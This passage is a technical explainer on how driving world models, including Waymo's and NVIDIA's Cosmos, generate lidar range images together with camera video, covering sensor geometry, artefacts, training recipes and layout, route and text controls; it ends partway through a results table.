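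Cars drive away, so the system also has to delete old surfaces from the record. If the record has a surface at 12 metres, but the latest sweep shows only surfaces at 20 metres in that direction and in the cells around it, the system counts a contradiction. After two contradictions, it deletes the cube. When the developers switched the record off, consistency over time became much worse.

LidarVerse handles one spinning lidar at a time, and its developers leave cars with several lidars, such as Waymo's, to future work.

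### What ties the output to one sensor

A lidar generator trained on data from one sensor imitates that sensor. Waymo's researchers treat converting from one set of sensors to another as a separate problem. *Sensor2Sensor* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns ordinary video into sensor recordings specific to a target vehicle. Waymo credits seven of the paper's 15 authors with key contributions to the World Model.

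The Waymo Open Dataset, first released publicly in 2019, shows how Waymo has recorded lidar. Its 20-second scenes come from cars with five lidars, one mid-range unit on top and four short-range units at the front, rear and sides. This hardware is several years older than the sixth-generation Driver, so the details have probably changed. *Perception*, Waymo's documentation page for these recordings, says that the dataset stores each lidar's point cloud as range images. It is reasonable to guess that the World Model also uses range images, but Waymo may have chosen a different format for generating lidar.

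The top lidar's beams are unevenly spaced vertically, and the dataset supplies the exact angle of every row. A generator has to produce distances for those exact angles. If software set a row's angle half a degree too high, a point 40 metres away would come out 35 centimetres too high. LidarVerse handles different beam patterns by giving the network a label for the sensor. From one map, it can generate sweeps in the patterns of three lidars, with 32, 64 and 128 beams.

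Each lidar is also mounted at a different position on the car. The dataset records this position in a calibration matrix, which converts coordinates relative to the sensor into coordinates relative to the car. A beam pointing five degrees below the horizontal hits a flat road 23 metres away if the lidar is two metres above the road, but less than six metres away if it is half a metre above. A model that generates output for several lidars therefore has to produce a consistent view of the same scene from each position.

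The dataset also limits the lidars to different maximum ranges, 75 metres for the top unit and 20 metres for the short-range units. Waymo applied these limits to the public release, so they do not show how far the sensors can measure, but a model trained on this data would learn to produce no returns beyond 75 metres.

The format also needs a way to record missing returns. *HelloWorld* rejects writing a zero in their cells because the network would then have to use one number to express both whether a surface exists and how far away it is. Suppose the network assigns equal probability to a pulse returning from a wall 40 metres away and to the pulse being lost. With zeros for missing returns, the average of the two answers is 20 metres, where there is nothing. With a separate validity value, the network can output a distance of 40 metres and a 50% chance of a return.

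A lidar pulse can produce more than one return, for example when part of the beam hits a branch and the rest continues to a wall. The Waymo dataset stores the two strongest returns in separate range images, which makes ten images for the five lidars. The Cosmos driving models and LidarVerse generate one return per direction. If the Waymo Driver uses second returns, its simulator has to generate them too, or the test leaves out part of the real input.

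Intensity depends on how a surface reflects the laser's wavelength. Car lidars generally use infrared light, which a normal camera image does not show. Two coats that look equally black in a photograph can reflect infrared very differently, depending on the dye. A network can learn that road signs and number plates reflect strongly, because they nearly always do, but it can only guess how strongly a coat reflects. The dataset also records elongation, which is how far the returning pulse has stretched beyond its normal length. Elongation can indicate that something smeared or refracted the light. Neither of NVIDIA's published formats includes it.

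The car moves while the lidar scans. At 20 metres per second and ten sweeps per second, it travels two metres between the first and last columns of one range image. This makes surfaces appear slightly bent and leaves a jump where the end of the sweep meets its beginning. Engineers can remove this distortion if they know the car's position at every moment, and the Waymo dataset supplies a position for each cell. NVIDIA left the distortion in its training sweeps so that its models learn to generate what a moving sensor produces. Whether a simulator should generate distorted or corrected sweeps depends on where its output enters the driving software.

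### Other ways to represent lidar

Some generators first build a description of the scene that does not depend on a particular sensor, then calculate what a lidar would measure in it. One example is a bird's-eye-view grid, which divides the area around the car into squares, as on a map. *Genesis* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts lidar points into such a grid, compresses it and generates new scenes in the compressed form. To get points back, it sends simulated rays through the decoded scene, much as a neural radiance field does, then deletes stray points from places that the model predicts are nearly empty.

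A car is the same size in this grid at 10 metres as at 60, but in a range image it shrinks with distance. Guo and colleagues can also transfer features from the camera images into the same grid, which helps make the camera and lidar outputs consistent. However, Wu and colleagues argue that converting points into bird's-eye-view or 3D grids loses fine shape detail and makes predictions less accurate.

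A 3D occupancy grid divides space into small cubes and marks each as full or empty. Zhao and colleagues describe UniScene as generating an occupancy grid first, then producing both camera images and lidar data from it, so that both follow the same shape. But the grid is very large. An area 100 metres square and eight metres high contains 10 million cubes with 20-centimetre sides, compared with 230,400 cells in a Cosmos range image. Halving the length of the sides would multiply the number of cubes by eight. Guo and colleagues add that training a system like UniScene requires recordings with occupancy labels, which are expensive to make.

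A network could also generate the points directly, without a grid. It could then place a point anywhere, but an unordered list of points is slow to process, and nothing would force the points to lie along a real sensor's beams. Liu and colleagues use points for a narrower task. Their system converts a finished range image from another generator into points and shifts them to correct errors.

The range image has a practical advantage for a developer who starts from a video model, because the model can process it with little change to its design. The main weakness of the range image is that neighboring cells can be far apart in space.

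### False points and wavy walls

Suppose a car is 10 metres away and a wall behind it is 40 metres away. In a photograph, a blurred edge between them gives a few pixels of mixed colour, which a viewer is unlikely to notice. In a range image, the same blur can average the two distances to 25 metres, and the conversion to 3D then puts a point in the empty space between the car and the wall. A row of such points can look like a thin object standing behind the car.

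A common training method encourages this error because it penalises the square of the difference between the prediction and the recording. If the cell is equally likely to show the car at 10 metres or the wall at 40, predicting either distance gives an average penalty of (0² + 30²) ÷ 2 = 450. Predicting 25 metres, which is wrong in both cases, gives a penalty of only 15² = 225. Wu and colleagues counter this with a second network that learns to tell real range images from reconstructed ones and penalises edges that look too soft.

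Liu and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental. They prove that, under a standard assumption about how smoothly the network responds to its input, the steepness of any edge in a generated range image has an upper limit. The proof does not give a value for that limit, so it alone does not show that the network cannot produce a jump from 10 to 40 metres. They also found fewer steep edges in generated images than in real sweeps, but that comparison left out jumps of more than 10 metres, so it offers little evidence about cases such as a car in front of a distant wall.

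Small errors in a generated range image also make flat walls wavy and round off their corners. A straight wall is a curve in a range image, because the distance grows as the beam turns away from the nearest point. A wall 10 metres away at its nearest point is 20 metres away along a beam 60 degrees to the side. The network has to reproduce this curve exactly for the wall to come out straight.

To correct both faults, Liu and colleagues trained a network that works in 3D, where the points of the car and the wall are 30 metres apart and no longer count as neighbours. For training, they needed generated sweeps with a known correct version. They obtained them by generating sweeps from the labels of real ones, so that a tree or a car appeared in roughly the same place in both. Sometimes the generator still put a whole wall at the wrong distance, and an ordinary penalty would have made the network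 concentrate on these large mistakes. They therefore used a penalty that levels off:

penalty = 1 − exp(−*e*² ÷ 2*ν*²)

where *e* is the error and *ν* sets the scale. With *ν* at half a metre, an error of 10 centimetres costs 0.02 and one of 50 centimetres costs 0.39, but errors of five and ten metres both cost practically 1. The network gains almost nothing by moving a misplaced wall slightly closer to the truth, so it learns to repair small distortions. It shifts points only along their original beams, which keeps the sensor's pattern intact.

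*HelloWorld* uses a similar correction, but also adds a penalty earlier, while its tokenizer trains. The penalty applies to any point in the empty gap between two surfaces, unless the recording also has a point there. This exception is important because real lidars produce some of these points when a single pulse falls partly on each surface, so a simulator that removed them all would be cleaner than a real sensor. The correction can move a return but cannot create a missing one.

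### Glass, water, snow and dark paint

A sharper range image does not help where the camera picture does not determine the lidar return, as with glass. A photograph of a shop window may show the reflection of a tree across the street. A laser pulse hitting the same window may bounce back to the sensor if it arrives almost head-on, pass through and return from a shelf inside, or bounce away and produce no return. The result depends on the angle and on what is behind the glass, and the picture may show neither clearly.

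In rain, drops in the air can send back weak echoes close to the car, and a film of water on the road reflects some of the light forward, away from the sensor. *Into the LidarVerse* shows that a network can learn some of this. One version of its generator was trained with weather descriptions that another model wrote from the camera images. When the description of a sunny scene was changed to rain, more returns went missing from the road surface. The paper shows this in a visual example but doesn't measure whether the right proportion disappeared.

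In falling snow, lidar can record returns from both a car and the flakes in front of it, and a format with one return per direction has to drop one of the two. Dark paint absorbs much of the laser light, so a black car at long range may produce only a few scattered points even when its outline is clear in the image. In both cases, many different sweeps are compatible with the same image. A generator trained on enough recordings can produce a typical sweep, with about the right number of gaps, but it cannot determine the particular sweep a real sensor would have recorded.

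Waymo's own driving logs should contain plenty of examples of ordinary rain and black cars, but the flooded cul-de-sac in its announcement is harder. Still water reflects most of the light that strikes it at a shallow angle, so a real lidar would probably get few returns from the surface and might record mirrored points below it. If Waymo's cars have rarely recorded standing water, the model has to use wet roads to infer where returns would be missing, and video of a flood can't correct that inference.

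## How further training adds lidar to a video model

Once lidar data has a picture-like form, the video model still has to learn which returns belong to which scene. Waymo describes this step only as "specialized post-training." It does not say whether the model generates both sensors' data together or the images first, which of Genie 3's weights Waymo changed, or whether general video stayed in the training data. Several other developers have published their methods, which differ on these points.

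### Learning from paired recordings

A car with cameras and lidar records both at once, so each moment of a drive gives a picture of the street and measured distances to the same surfaces, and nobody has to label anything. If the picture shows a parked van, the recorded lidar sweep contains the returns that the network should generate for it. The network can learn general relations from many such pairs, for example that distances jump at the outline of a vehicle and that number plates return strong echoes.

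The network can't copy values from each pixel to a fixed lidar cell, because the sensors sit in different places. Suppose a camera is one metre to the side of the lidar and both face forward. A post five metres straight ahead of the lidar appears about 11 degrees off-centre in the camera image, while a building 50 metres straight ahead appears only about one degree off-centre. The pixel that matches a given lidar cell therefore depends on the object's distance, which the model has to generate.

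Other kinds of training data are less complete. General video has no lidar. Computer-generated scenes supply exact distances, but they reproduce missing returns and stray echoes only as well as their programmers modelled them. Waymo has very many paired camera and lidar recordings from its own cars, so post-training very likely relies on them.

### Generating both sensors together

In a joint design, one network removes the noise from the camera and lidar latents in the same run. Both start as random numbers, and at each step attention lets the half-finished picture and lidar sweep influence each other. For example, a grey patch forming in the picture could become a van two metres tall at a distance of 40 metres or a lorry four metres tall at 80 metres. If the lidar latents start to resemble a surface at 40 metres, the patch can become the van.

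NVIDIA's Cosmos driving models work this way, using one network for both camera and lidar. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* describes separate input and output layers that convert each sensor's latents to and from a common internal format. In between, camera and lidar tokens pass through the same layers with the same weights.

Zhao and colleagues built UniDriveDreamer, another joint design, from a version of Wan 2.1 with 1.3 billion weights. It puts the camera and lidar tokens into one sequence, where every token can draw on every other. Zhao and colleagues object to generating lidar from finished images, because information then flows only one way and the two outputs agree less well.

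They also had to deal with a mismatch between the latents. A pre-trained video model works with latents that have a certain average and spread, and latents from a separate lidar tokenizer can have very different ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore rescale them:

aligned latent = (lidar latent − *m*₁) ÷ *s*₁ × *s*₂ + *m*₂

where *m*₁ and *s*₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the lidar latents, and *m*₂ and *s*₂ are those of the camera latents from the same drives. If the lidar latents have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the camera latents have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then a lidar latent of 2.5 becomes 1. The rescaling adds no information about the scene, but it moves the new data into the range that the existing weights can handle. In the paper's visual example, the points and pictures match less well without it.

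Wang and colleagues at Waymo have also used a joint design, in a separate and much smaller model with about 250 million weights. It has one branch for the cameras and one for the lidar, connected by attention in every block. The lidar branch generates range images with distance, intensity, elongation and validity. This model shows what Waymo researchers have tried, but the World Model may work differently.

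Wang and colleagues also trained the same model with and without lidar to measure how much adding it harms the camera images. Adding lidar raised a standard measure of how far generated images differ from real ones from 6.20 to 6.47, or about 4%. The two outputs apparently compete a little for the network's capacity.

Joint generation has other weaknesses. Video without lidar can train only the camera side. The picture and the lidar sweep can also agree with each other and both be wrong. If both place a pedestrian two metres too far away, the test is wrong too.

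### Generating the images first

The alternative is to finish the images first and then generate the lidar data from them. In *HelloWorld*, one network generates seven camera views, a second sharpens them and a third generates the lidar data. The lidar network receives the camera latents without noise and keeps them fixed while it removes noise from the lidar latents. It also receives each lidar position's horizontal direction and which cameras cover that position, so it doesn't have to learn the sensor arrangement from the data alone.

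Error in the latents is a poor measure of error in the scene, because a small change in a latent can put a point in mid-air. *HelloWorld* therefore adds a second check during training. It decodes the network's current estimate into a range image and compares it with the recorded one. The comparison covers distances, missing returns, the sharpness of edges and any points in gaps that should be empty. *HelloWorld* freezes the decoder's weights during this check, because otherwise training could adjust the decoder to compensate for the generator's mistakes instead of correcting the generator.

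This design is easier to build in parts because developers can train the lidar network on recorded images without changing the image generator, and can later replace either one. The lidar network's task also resembles estimating depth from video, which video models already do well when adapted for it.

The main drawback is that the lidar network cannot correct the image. For example, a generated car might have wheels that meet the road at 20 metres but a roof height that fits a car at 25 metres. A joint model could resolve the conflict while both outputs are still noisy. An image-first model has to place the car at one distance in the lidar sweep and leave the image unchanged.

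Most of the error in *HelloWorld* seems to come from the step from images to lidar. With recorded images as input, the generated distances were off by an average of 2.28 metres over 100 clips. When a later version of the tokenizer compressed and decoded real sweeps, the average error was 0.40 metres. The tests differ in some details, so the comparison is approximate.

Those tests used recorded images, but a simulator has to use generated ones, which contain different flaws. *HelloWorld* warns that good results on recorded images do not guarantee good results on generated ones. It shows lidar generated from artificial morning and fog scenes, but no real sweeps of those scenes exist for comparison.

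Guo and colleagues measured how lidar output changes when it is based on generated images instead of recorded ones. Their system, Genesis, converts the camera branch's finished images into features on a bird's-eye-view grid and passes these to the lidar generator. They ran it with both kinds of images on scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of city drives, and measured the Chamfer distance, which is based on how far each point in one cloud is from the nearest point in the other. One second into the simulation, the distance was 0.611 with recorded images and 0.634 with generated ones. After three seconds, it was 0.633 with recorded images and 0.641 with generated ones.

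These losses are small, but the lidar generator in Genesis also receives the road layout and a 3D box for each road user. Because these inputs already fix the position of every car, flaws in the images are less likely to degrade the lidar output. An invented scene containing an object without an accurate box would be a harder test.

The published scores don't show which design is better, because the systems also differ in their starting models, data and tokenizers. An image-first design could convert dashcam video without any change, and a joint model could do it by holding the camera latents fixed and generating only the rest, so Waymo's ability to convert dashcam video doesn't show which design it chose.

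### Matching the streams in time

A joint model has to compare data from the same moment, but the Cosmos sensors run at different rates. The cameras record 30 frames per second, and the lidar completes 10 sweeps in the same time. The camera tokenizer merges four frames into one latent step, so camera steps are 4 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.133 seconds apart, while lidar steps are 0.1 seconds apart.

NVIDIA matches the camera and lidar streams by capture time because pairing them by step number would misalign them. Camera step 30, at 4.0 seconds, would go with lidar sweep 30, at 3.0 seconds, and a car crossing the road at 10 metres per second would move 10 metres between the two.

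The two series of steps line up every 0.4 seconds, which is three camera steps or four lidar sweeps. NVIDIA uses the same interval to limit attention between sensors. A lidar token from 2.0 seconds into the clip can draw only on camera tokens from 1.6 to 2.0 seconds, but it can draw on lidar tokens from the whole clip. NVIDIA also tried a window that reached 0.2 seconds in each direction, which gave worse results.

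The limit saves a lot of computation because attention compares tokens in pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens. For 11 cameras and 100 steps, *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* calculates that comparing different cameras only at matching times would reduce the computation for camera attention by a factor of 9.9. The actual window is wider, so it saves somewhat less.

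The number of tokens in the window follows from the image size. At 832 × 480 pixels, the tokenizer reduces each image to 52 × 30 latent positions. The generator groups these into blocks of two by two, which leaves 26 × 15 = 390 tokens. For 0.4 seconds of data from NVIDIA's standard set of seven cameras and one lidar, the totals are

camera: 7 cameras × 3 steps × 390 = 8,190 tokens

lidar: 4 sweeps × 904 = 3,616 tokens

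The lidar accounts for about 31% of the tokens, three times as many as any single camera.

The network needs to know where a token comes from as well as its time. Tokens at the same place in two camera images have the same position code, even if the cameras face opposite directions. NVIDIA therefore adds a learned set of numbers to each token to identify its sensor. This works well when each camera always sits in the same place, as in NVIDIA's recordings. Wang and colleagues instead supply the starting point and direction of the light ray for each position in a camera image. Waymo fits its sensors to several kinds of vehicle, so it has a reason to prefer this explicit geometry.

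Other systems avoid the difference in speed. The cameras in the *HelloWorld* fleet record 10 frames per second, and the system generates one lidar sweep for each frame. Zhao and colleagues use 12 frames and 12 sweeps per second, and their lidar tokenizer merges four sweeps into one step, just as their camera tokenizer merges four frames. The camera and lidar steps then match one to one, but each lidar step has to represent a third of a second of movement.

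### Training the Cosmos model in stages

NVIDIA trained its models on about 988,000 recordings, which it divided into about 1.5 million pieces of up to 400 camera frames each, or at most 5,700 hours of driving. Zhao and colleagues trained UniDriveDreamer on only 700 sequences of about 20 seconds each, less than four hours in total. A small collection can evidently teach a video model to produce plausible lidar for similar streets, but it contains far fewer unusual objects than a large one.

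NVIDIA froze both tokenizers, so the generator's target latents for a given sweep stayed the same throughout training. It also froze the part of Cosmos 3 that processes text. Training changed the layers that generate the images and lidar, the input and output layers, and the numbers that identify each sensor. It ran on 512 GPUs in three phases and produced the whole-clip version of the model.

| Phase | Weight updates | Camera data | Lidar data |
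|---|---|---|---|
| Each sensor separately | 60,000 | One camera, up to 397 frames (13.2 seconds) | 21 sweeps (2 seconds) |
| Short joint clips | 20,000 | Several cameras, 61 frames each (2 seconds) | 21 sweeps (2 seconds) |
| Long joint clips | 20,000 | Several cameras, up to 397 frames each (13.2 seconds) | Up to 133 sweeps (13.2 seconds) |

In the first phase, every example contains either camera images or lidar sweeps. The network adapts to driving video and learns what a sweep looks like and how it changes from one tenth of a second to the next. The second phase introduces matching data from both sensors, so the network can learn how a van in the image relates to a van in the sweep. The third phase extends this to longer events, such as a car overtaking and moving out of view.

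NVIDIA also tried going straight to joint training on full-length clips, but it reports that the model improved slowly, especially in lidar quality. This is probably because the network had to learn what a lidar sweep looks like, how it relates to the camera images and how things move over 13 seconds, all at once. The full-length clips are also much larger. With seven cameras at 832 × 480, a two-second clip has about 63,000 camera and lidar tokens, and a 13.2-second clip has about 393,000.

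In the joint phases, NVIDIA removed the lidar from 10% of the examples so that the finished model could also generate images alone.

### Balancing camera and lidar errors

For lidar as for video, the Cosmos model learns denoising by predicting *n* − *x*, the direction from the clean latent *x* to the noise *n*. If *v* is its prediction, the loss for one sensor type is the average squared error:

*L* = average of (*v* − (*n* − *x*))²

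NVIDIA calculates this average separately for the cameras and the lidar, then combines the two with weights of 1:2:

total loss = *L*(camera) + 2 × *L*(lidar)

If the camera loss is 0.10 and the lidar loss is 0.15, the total is 0.40 because the lidar loss counts twice. Reducing the lidar loss by 0.01 lowers the total by 0.02, while the same reduction in the camera loss lowers it by 0.01. Training therefore puts more weight on lidar errors. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* says the two losses are averaged separately because camera and lidar have different numbers of tokens and latents of different sizes. The extra weight presumably helps because the original model had never generated lidar.

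The separate averages by themselves give lidar much more weight. Each camera token represents 4 × 48 = 192 numbers and each lidar token 128, so the 0.4-second example has about 1.57 million camera numbers and 0.46 million lidar numbers. A single average over all of them would give lidar 23% of the weight, and less with more cameras. NVIDIA's method gives it two thirds, regardless of the number of cameras.

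### Waymo's elephant

The elephant in Waymo's announcement is a hard test of the claim that knowledge passes from video to lidar. Waymo describes such encounters as almost impossible to capture at scale, so its paired recordings probably contain few elephants or none. Waymo could have added computer-generated animals with simulated lidar to the training data, but it has not said that it did.

Without such additions, the network has to produce the animal's lidar shape by combining two kinds of knowledge. It learned the animal's outline, how its legs move and how it blocks the view of whatever is behind it from general video. It learned how pictures relate to lidar from driving recordings of vans, walls, pedestrians and perhaps a few dogs and horses.

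This could work because much of that relation does not depend on what the object is. Distances jump wherever one object hides another, and a foot on the road is as far away as the road beneath it. The tests by Huang and colleagues also showed that large video generators contain usable information about a scene's shape. If the network represents an elephant's shape much as it represents a horse's, the layers that turn shape into distance may not need elephant examples.

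A range image also divides an animal into small pieces. At a distance of 12 metres, neighbouring columns on the Cosmos grid are about four centimetres apart and a token spans about 67 centimetres, which might cover part of a leg or flank. Even if driving recordings contain no elephants, they contain many curved surfaces of about that size.

The overall shape could still be wrong. Seen from the side, a body 1.5 metres across might be 12 metres away at its nearest point and about 75 centimetres farther at its upper edge. A network that learned about large grey objects from lorries might generate a flat side instead, even though the camera image would look the same. Thin parts such as the tail could also be lost. A tail five centimetres wide covers only one or two columns, and *HelloWorld* lists thin structures among the things that lidar compression can lose.

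The model could also get an object's size wrong. An elephant three metres tall at 12 metres and a calf half as tall at six metres fill the same number of pixels. The model can normally distinguish them by where their feet meet the road, but if a parked car hides the feet, it has to rely on whatever it learned about the size of elephants from general video.

The model also has to estimate how strongly dry, wrinkled skin reflects the laser light from similar-looking surfaces, such as asphalt or grey cloth. A bad estimate would mostly produce the wrong intensities at 12 metres, but at 100 metres it could also produce too many or too few returns. UniDriveDreamer avoids part of the problem by generating no intensity values, but its output would not be enough for driving software that uses them.

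Waymo presents the encounter as an interactive point cloud, so viewers can judge the animal's outline from different sides. They can't check the distances, because the scene is invented and there is no real lidar scan to compare them with.

### What post-training can erase

The model also has to keep its knowledge of elephants during post-training. The same weights contribute to many abilities, and training on ordinary drives does not penalise the network for getting worse at generating elephants. Researchers call such losses catastrophic forgetting. In a joint model, the picture could deteriorate, or it could stay good while the network loses the connection between the animal's appearance and its shape and generates lidar returns more like those of a van.

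One protection is to keep general data in the training mix. In the first stage of *HelloWorld*, general video makes up about 65% of the training clips. But each clip from the company's fleet contains seven camera views, which this stage treats as separate examples, so fleet recordings make up about 79% of the views. The later stages need synchronised cameras or labelled road layouts, which only the fleet recordings have, so general video no longer provides this protection.

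Developers can also add new parts without changing the model's output at first. *HelloWorld* adds attention between cameras and multiplies the new branch's output by weights that start at zero, so the branch has no effect until training changes those weights. The paper notes that this protects the model only when the branch is added. Developers need separate tests to find out whether earlier abilities survive the training that follows.

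NVIDIA's recipe offers less protection against forgetting because it uses driving recordings in all three phases and retrains the layers that generate the images. An image-first design has an advantage because its developers can train the lidar network without changing the camera generator, although the camera generator can still lose earlier knowledge while it learns to produce driving video.

Gabeur and colleagues mixed old and new training data so that their image generator kept its earlier skills while it learned to estimate depth. Waymo could do the same if Google DeepMind gave it access to Genie 3's training videos. Those videos have no lidar, but training on them could still preserve the model's ability to generate an elephant in its camera output.

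### Tests on unfamiliar objects

Published tests address the elephant problem only indirectly. Wang and colleagues gave their model dashcam and internet videos that included night-time near-collisions and crashes. For 40 examples, 26 people ranked the lidar output of three models by realism and agreement with the input image. They ranked the new model first in 68% of the dashcam cases and 58% of the internet cases, compared with 33% expected by chance.

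For the camera images, the corresponding figures were 83% and 85%. The smaller lead for lidar could mean that the three models' sweeps were more alike, or that people find point clouds harder to judge. The rankings measure which output people preferred, not whether its distances were correct.

In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) present a joint model that generates six camera views and one lidar stream, using the same tokenizer for both sensors. They tested it on a rare object, a truck carrying trees, and adapted it with a handful of real clips of such trucks. To limit forgetting, they balanced rare and common clips and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

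They then added 500 generated clips to 50,000 real ones and trained an object detector on the combined set. The share of tree-carrying trucks it found rose from 1.0% to 69.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary scenes hardly changed, at 66.8% compared with 66.7%. The generated trucks were realistic enough to be useful. But a detector can find a truck whose shape is somewhat wrong, and the generator had trained on real examples of these trucks, while Waymo may not have real examples of elephants.

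Developers could test this directly by leaving one type of object out of the paired recordings but keeping it in the general video. After training, they would have the model generate that object and compare its size, distance and number of lidar returns with those in real sweeps. Horses would be a good choice because general video contains many of them and a large fleet has probably recorded some with lidar.

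## How routes, road layouts, text and ordinary video steer the output

A trained model can generate many plausible drives, but a test usually needs a particular route, certain traffic and sometimes certain weather. The Waymo World Model accepts driving actions, scene layout and language as controls, and it can also start from an ordinary video. Waymo has shown results for each but hasn't explained how the inputs enter the model. NVIDIA's Cosmos driving models show one way to do it.

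### Waymo's three controls

With driving action control, the engineer specifies the simulated car's movements, and the model generates what each sensor would record along that path. Waymo demonstrated this by simulating recorded drives on their original routes and on completely new ones. On a new route, the model has to generate whatever the original car's sensors didn't record, which is where pure reconstruction fails.

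With scene layout control, an engineer can put a van in a chosen place, set its path, switch a traffic signal or change the road itself. The model must generate everything the layout doesn't specify, such as the van's paint, shadow and lidar returns. Waymo's demonstration shows generated scenes following such layouts.

Language control needs the least input and leaves the most detail for the model to fill in. Waymo shows scenes at six times of day and in five kinds of weather, as well as scenes generated entirely from text, including a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex and a tropical street with palm trees under snow. If an engineer writes only that there is a lion in the road, the model sets the width of the road, the position of the parked cars and the distance to the lion. That is enough to test whether the Driver reacts to a lion at all, but a test in which the lion steps out from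 behind a van 15 metres ahead also needs a layout. Waymo does not say how freely engineers can combine the controls.

### How a control reaches both sensors

The Cosmos driving models receive the layout as moving drawings. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* describes software that draws the street from a 3D description, as each camera would see it, including lens distortion. The drawings show lane lines, road edges, crossings, poles, signs and traffic lights, with a 3D box for each road user. The box's colour shows the type of object, and its shading shows the direction the object faces.

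The model doesn't need the route as a separate input, because the software draws each frame from the simulated car's current position, and the generated street has to move with the drawings. The model compresses the drawings with the same tokenizer as the camera images and adds no noise to them, so it can use exact positions at every denoising step.

For the lidar, NVIDIA draws the map along the sensor's beams, producing a range image of the road structure. NVIDIA describes this drawing as map geometry, so the positions of other vehicles probably reach the lidar through the camera tokens, which reflect how the boxes affect the images. LidarVerse, the lidar-only generator, includes the boxes in its lidar drawing.

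Text specifies the scene's appearance. Each camera uses only its own caption, because the same van may move left in one image and right in another. The lidar uses all the captions because it covers the full circle. Engineers don't have to write the 11 captions by hand, because a separate model that handles images and text can generate them from the drawings, time of day, weather, road condition and region. It keeps the captions consistent, so the van is white in every view. The drawings show a sign's category but not its lettering, so the number on a speed limit sign has to come from the caption or be filled in by the generator.

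Cheng and colleagues give their model, M4World, numbers instead of drawings. For each object, they combine the eight corners of its box, its category, a picture and a written description into one token, which the network can use to generate camera or lidar data. The picture can specify a particular kind of truck, whereas the box gives only the truck's size and position. But the network has to learn where a box with those corners appears in each camera's image, while NVIDIA's software calculates the position.

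### Going ahead instead of yielding

Suppose that a recorded car waited at a junction while a van crossed from the left. In the simulation, the car sets off instead, accelerating at 3 metres per second squared. After two seconds it has travelled ½ × 3 × 2² = 6 metres and is moving at 6 metres per second. If the van is where it was in the recording, its distance and direction from the sensors follow from

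distance = √(metres ahead² + metres to the left²)

direction = arctan(metres to the left ÷ metres ahead)

For simplicity, the camera and lidar in this example sit at the same point, the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the van is two metres tall.

| Two seconds after the start | Recorded car, still waiting | Simulated car, 6 metres farther on |
|---|---|---|
| Van's position | 15 m ahead, 8 m to the left | 9 m ahead, 8 m to the left |
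| Lidar distance | 17.0 m | 12.0 m |
| Direction | 28° to the left | 42° to the left |
| Position in the image | 533 pixels left of centre | 889 pixels left of centre |
| Height in the image | 133 pixels | 222 pixels |

The van has to grow and move outwards in the camera images, while its lidar returns get closer and shift by about 68 columns on the Cosmos grid. Almost twice as many beams now hit the van. The beams that used to hit it continue to whatever is behind it, and the images must show that newly visible area too. The raw sweep should also show motion distortion, because the car now travels 60 centimetres while the lidar scans. From the car's new position, the sensors can detect objects farther into the side street, and any parked cars the model invents there have to appear in both the images and the lidar output.

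The van's driver might react too, perhaps by braking when the other car sets off. If the van instead keeps to its recorded speed of, say, 6 metres per second, the two vehicles collide about a second later. Seo, Seo and colleagues (2026) point out in *BirdDreams* that a layout replayed from a recording rules out such reactions. A separate traffic model can calculate new paths for the other vehicles, but the result depends on how well that model predicts people's behaviour.

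BirdDreams instead learns how other traffic reacts, and it doesn't need that traffic's future positions. It generates camera video together with a simple plan view of the roads and vehicles, but no lidar. In some examples, the simulated car cuts into a lane and the vehicle behind slows down. People judged the surrounding traffic more realistic in its videos than in those from a version without the plan view.

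The plan view also helps the model follow a route given in metres, including slight steering movements that video generators can fail to reproduce. In a plan, unlike in a camera image, everything stationary shifts by the same amount when the car drives forward. At five pixels per metre, driving two metres forward moves the plan down by 10 pixels. BirdDreams shifts and rotates its latest plan along the requested route and uses the result as a guide for the next frames. The guide accounts only for the simulated car's movement, and the model then adds the movement of the others.

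Waymo's engineers can specify how other road users behave, but Waymo has not said whether those road users can also react on their own. This matters as much as image quality when judging whether the Driver could have gone ahead, because a van that always or never brakes would make that decision look safer or more dangerous than it was.

### When the controls conflict

A route change can make the text wrong. NVIDIA's captions include times, and its example describes signs passing out of view within particular seconds. If the car yielded to a van in the recording, the caption might say that the van crosses in front of a stationary car, while the drawings now show the car moving. For such cases, NVIDIA's prompt includes a standing instruction that the map "takes precedence in any conflict". It also prohibits adding vehicles, pedestrians, signs or road markings that are absent from the drawings.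 The model learned to follow this instruction from examples, so it isn't guaranteed to follow it every time.

The rule can also produce the wrong scene. Heavy snow hides lane markings, but the drawings still contain them. If the model follows the map exactly, it generates a snowy street with clearly visible lanes, which makes the test easier than a real drive in snow. An engineer could avoid this by removing the markings from the camera drawings, as long as the Driver's own map stays unchanged.

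Weather also has to change both the camera and lidar output. If a model showed snow on the road but left the lidar as it was on a sunny day, the Driver would get conflicting data about the weather. NVIDIA tested this on one motorway scene by changing only the weather sentence in all 11 captions. It ran 10 kinds of weather with three sets of starting noise each, and counted how many cells of the range image contained a return.

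| Weather in the captions | Cells with a return | Change from sunny | Average intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 58.7% | – | 0.128 |
| Rain | 43.4% | −26% | 0.078 |
| Fog | 47.8% | −19% | 0.169 |
| Snow | 54.3% | −7% | 0.157 |

Rain mostly removed returns from the nearby road, and fog removed those beyond 50 metres. Both patterns are physically reasonable, since real wet roads return less light and fog weakens a pulse more the farther it travels. The result for snow is less clear because its number of returns overlapped with the range of the three sunny runs, although its average intensity was 23% higher.

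The shape of the scene stayed fairly stable. Where a run and its sunny counterpart both had a return, their distances differed by 2.8 to 5.1 metres on average, less than the 5.9 to 6.7 metres between sunny runs with different starting noise. These differences are still large, and they show how much the map and text leave undetermined. The experiment shows that a sentence about the weather affects the lidar, but it can't show whether the size of the effect is realistic without real sweeps of the same road in rain or snow.

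### How closely the output follows the controls

NVIDIA measured how well its models follow a layout on 319 test scenes. Software compared each box with the objects that another network found in the generated images. It counted the boxes with a matching object, the boxes without one and the objects that belonged to no box, and combined them into a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × found ÷ (2 × found + missing + extra)

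A perfect result is 1. People also rated the traffic lights and signs from 1 to 3 and judged whether the road surface and weather matched the text.

| Control | Whole-clip model | Streaming model | Older model (Cosmos-Transfer2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (F1) | 0.908 | 0.853 | 0.741 |
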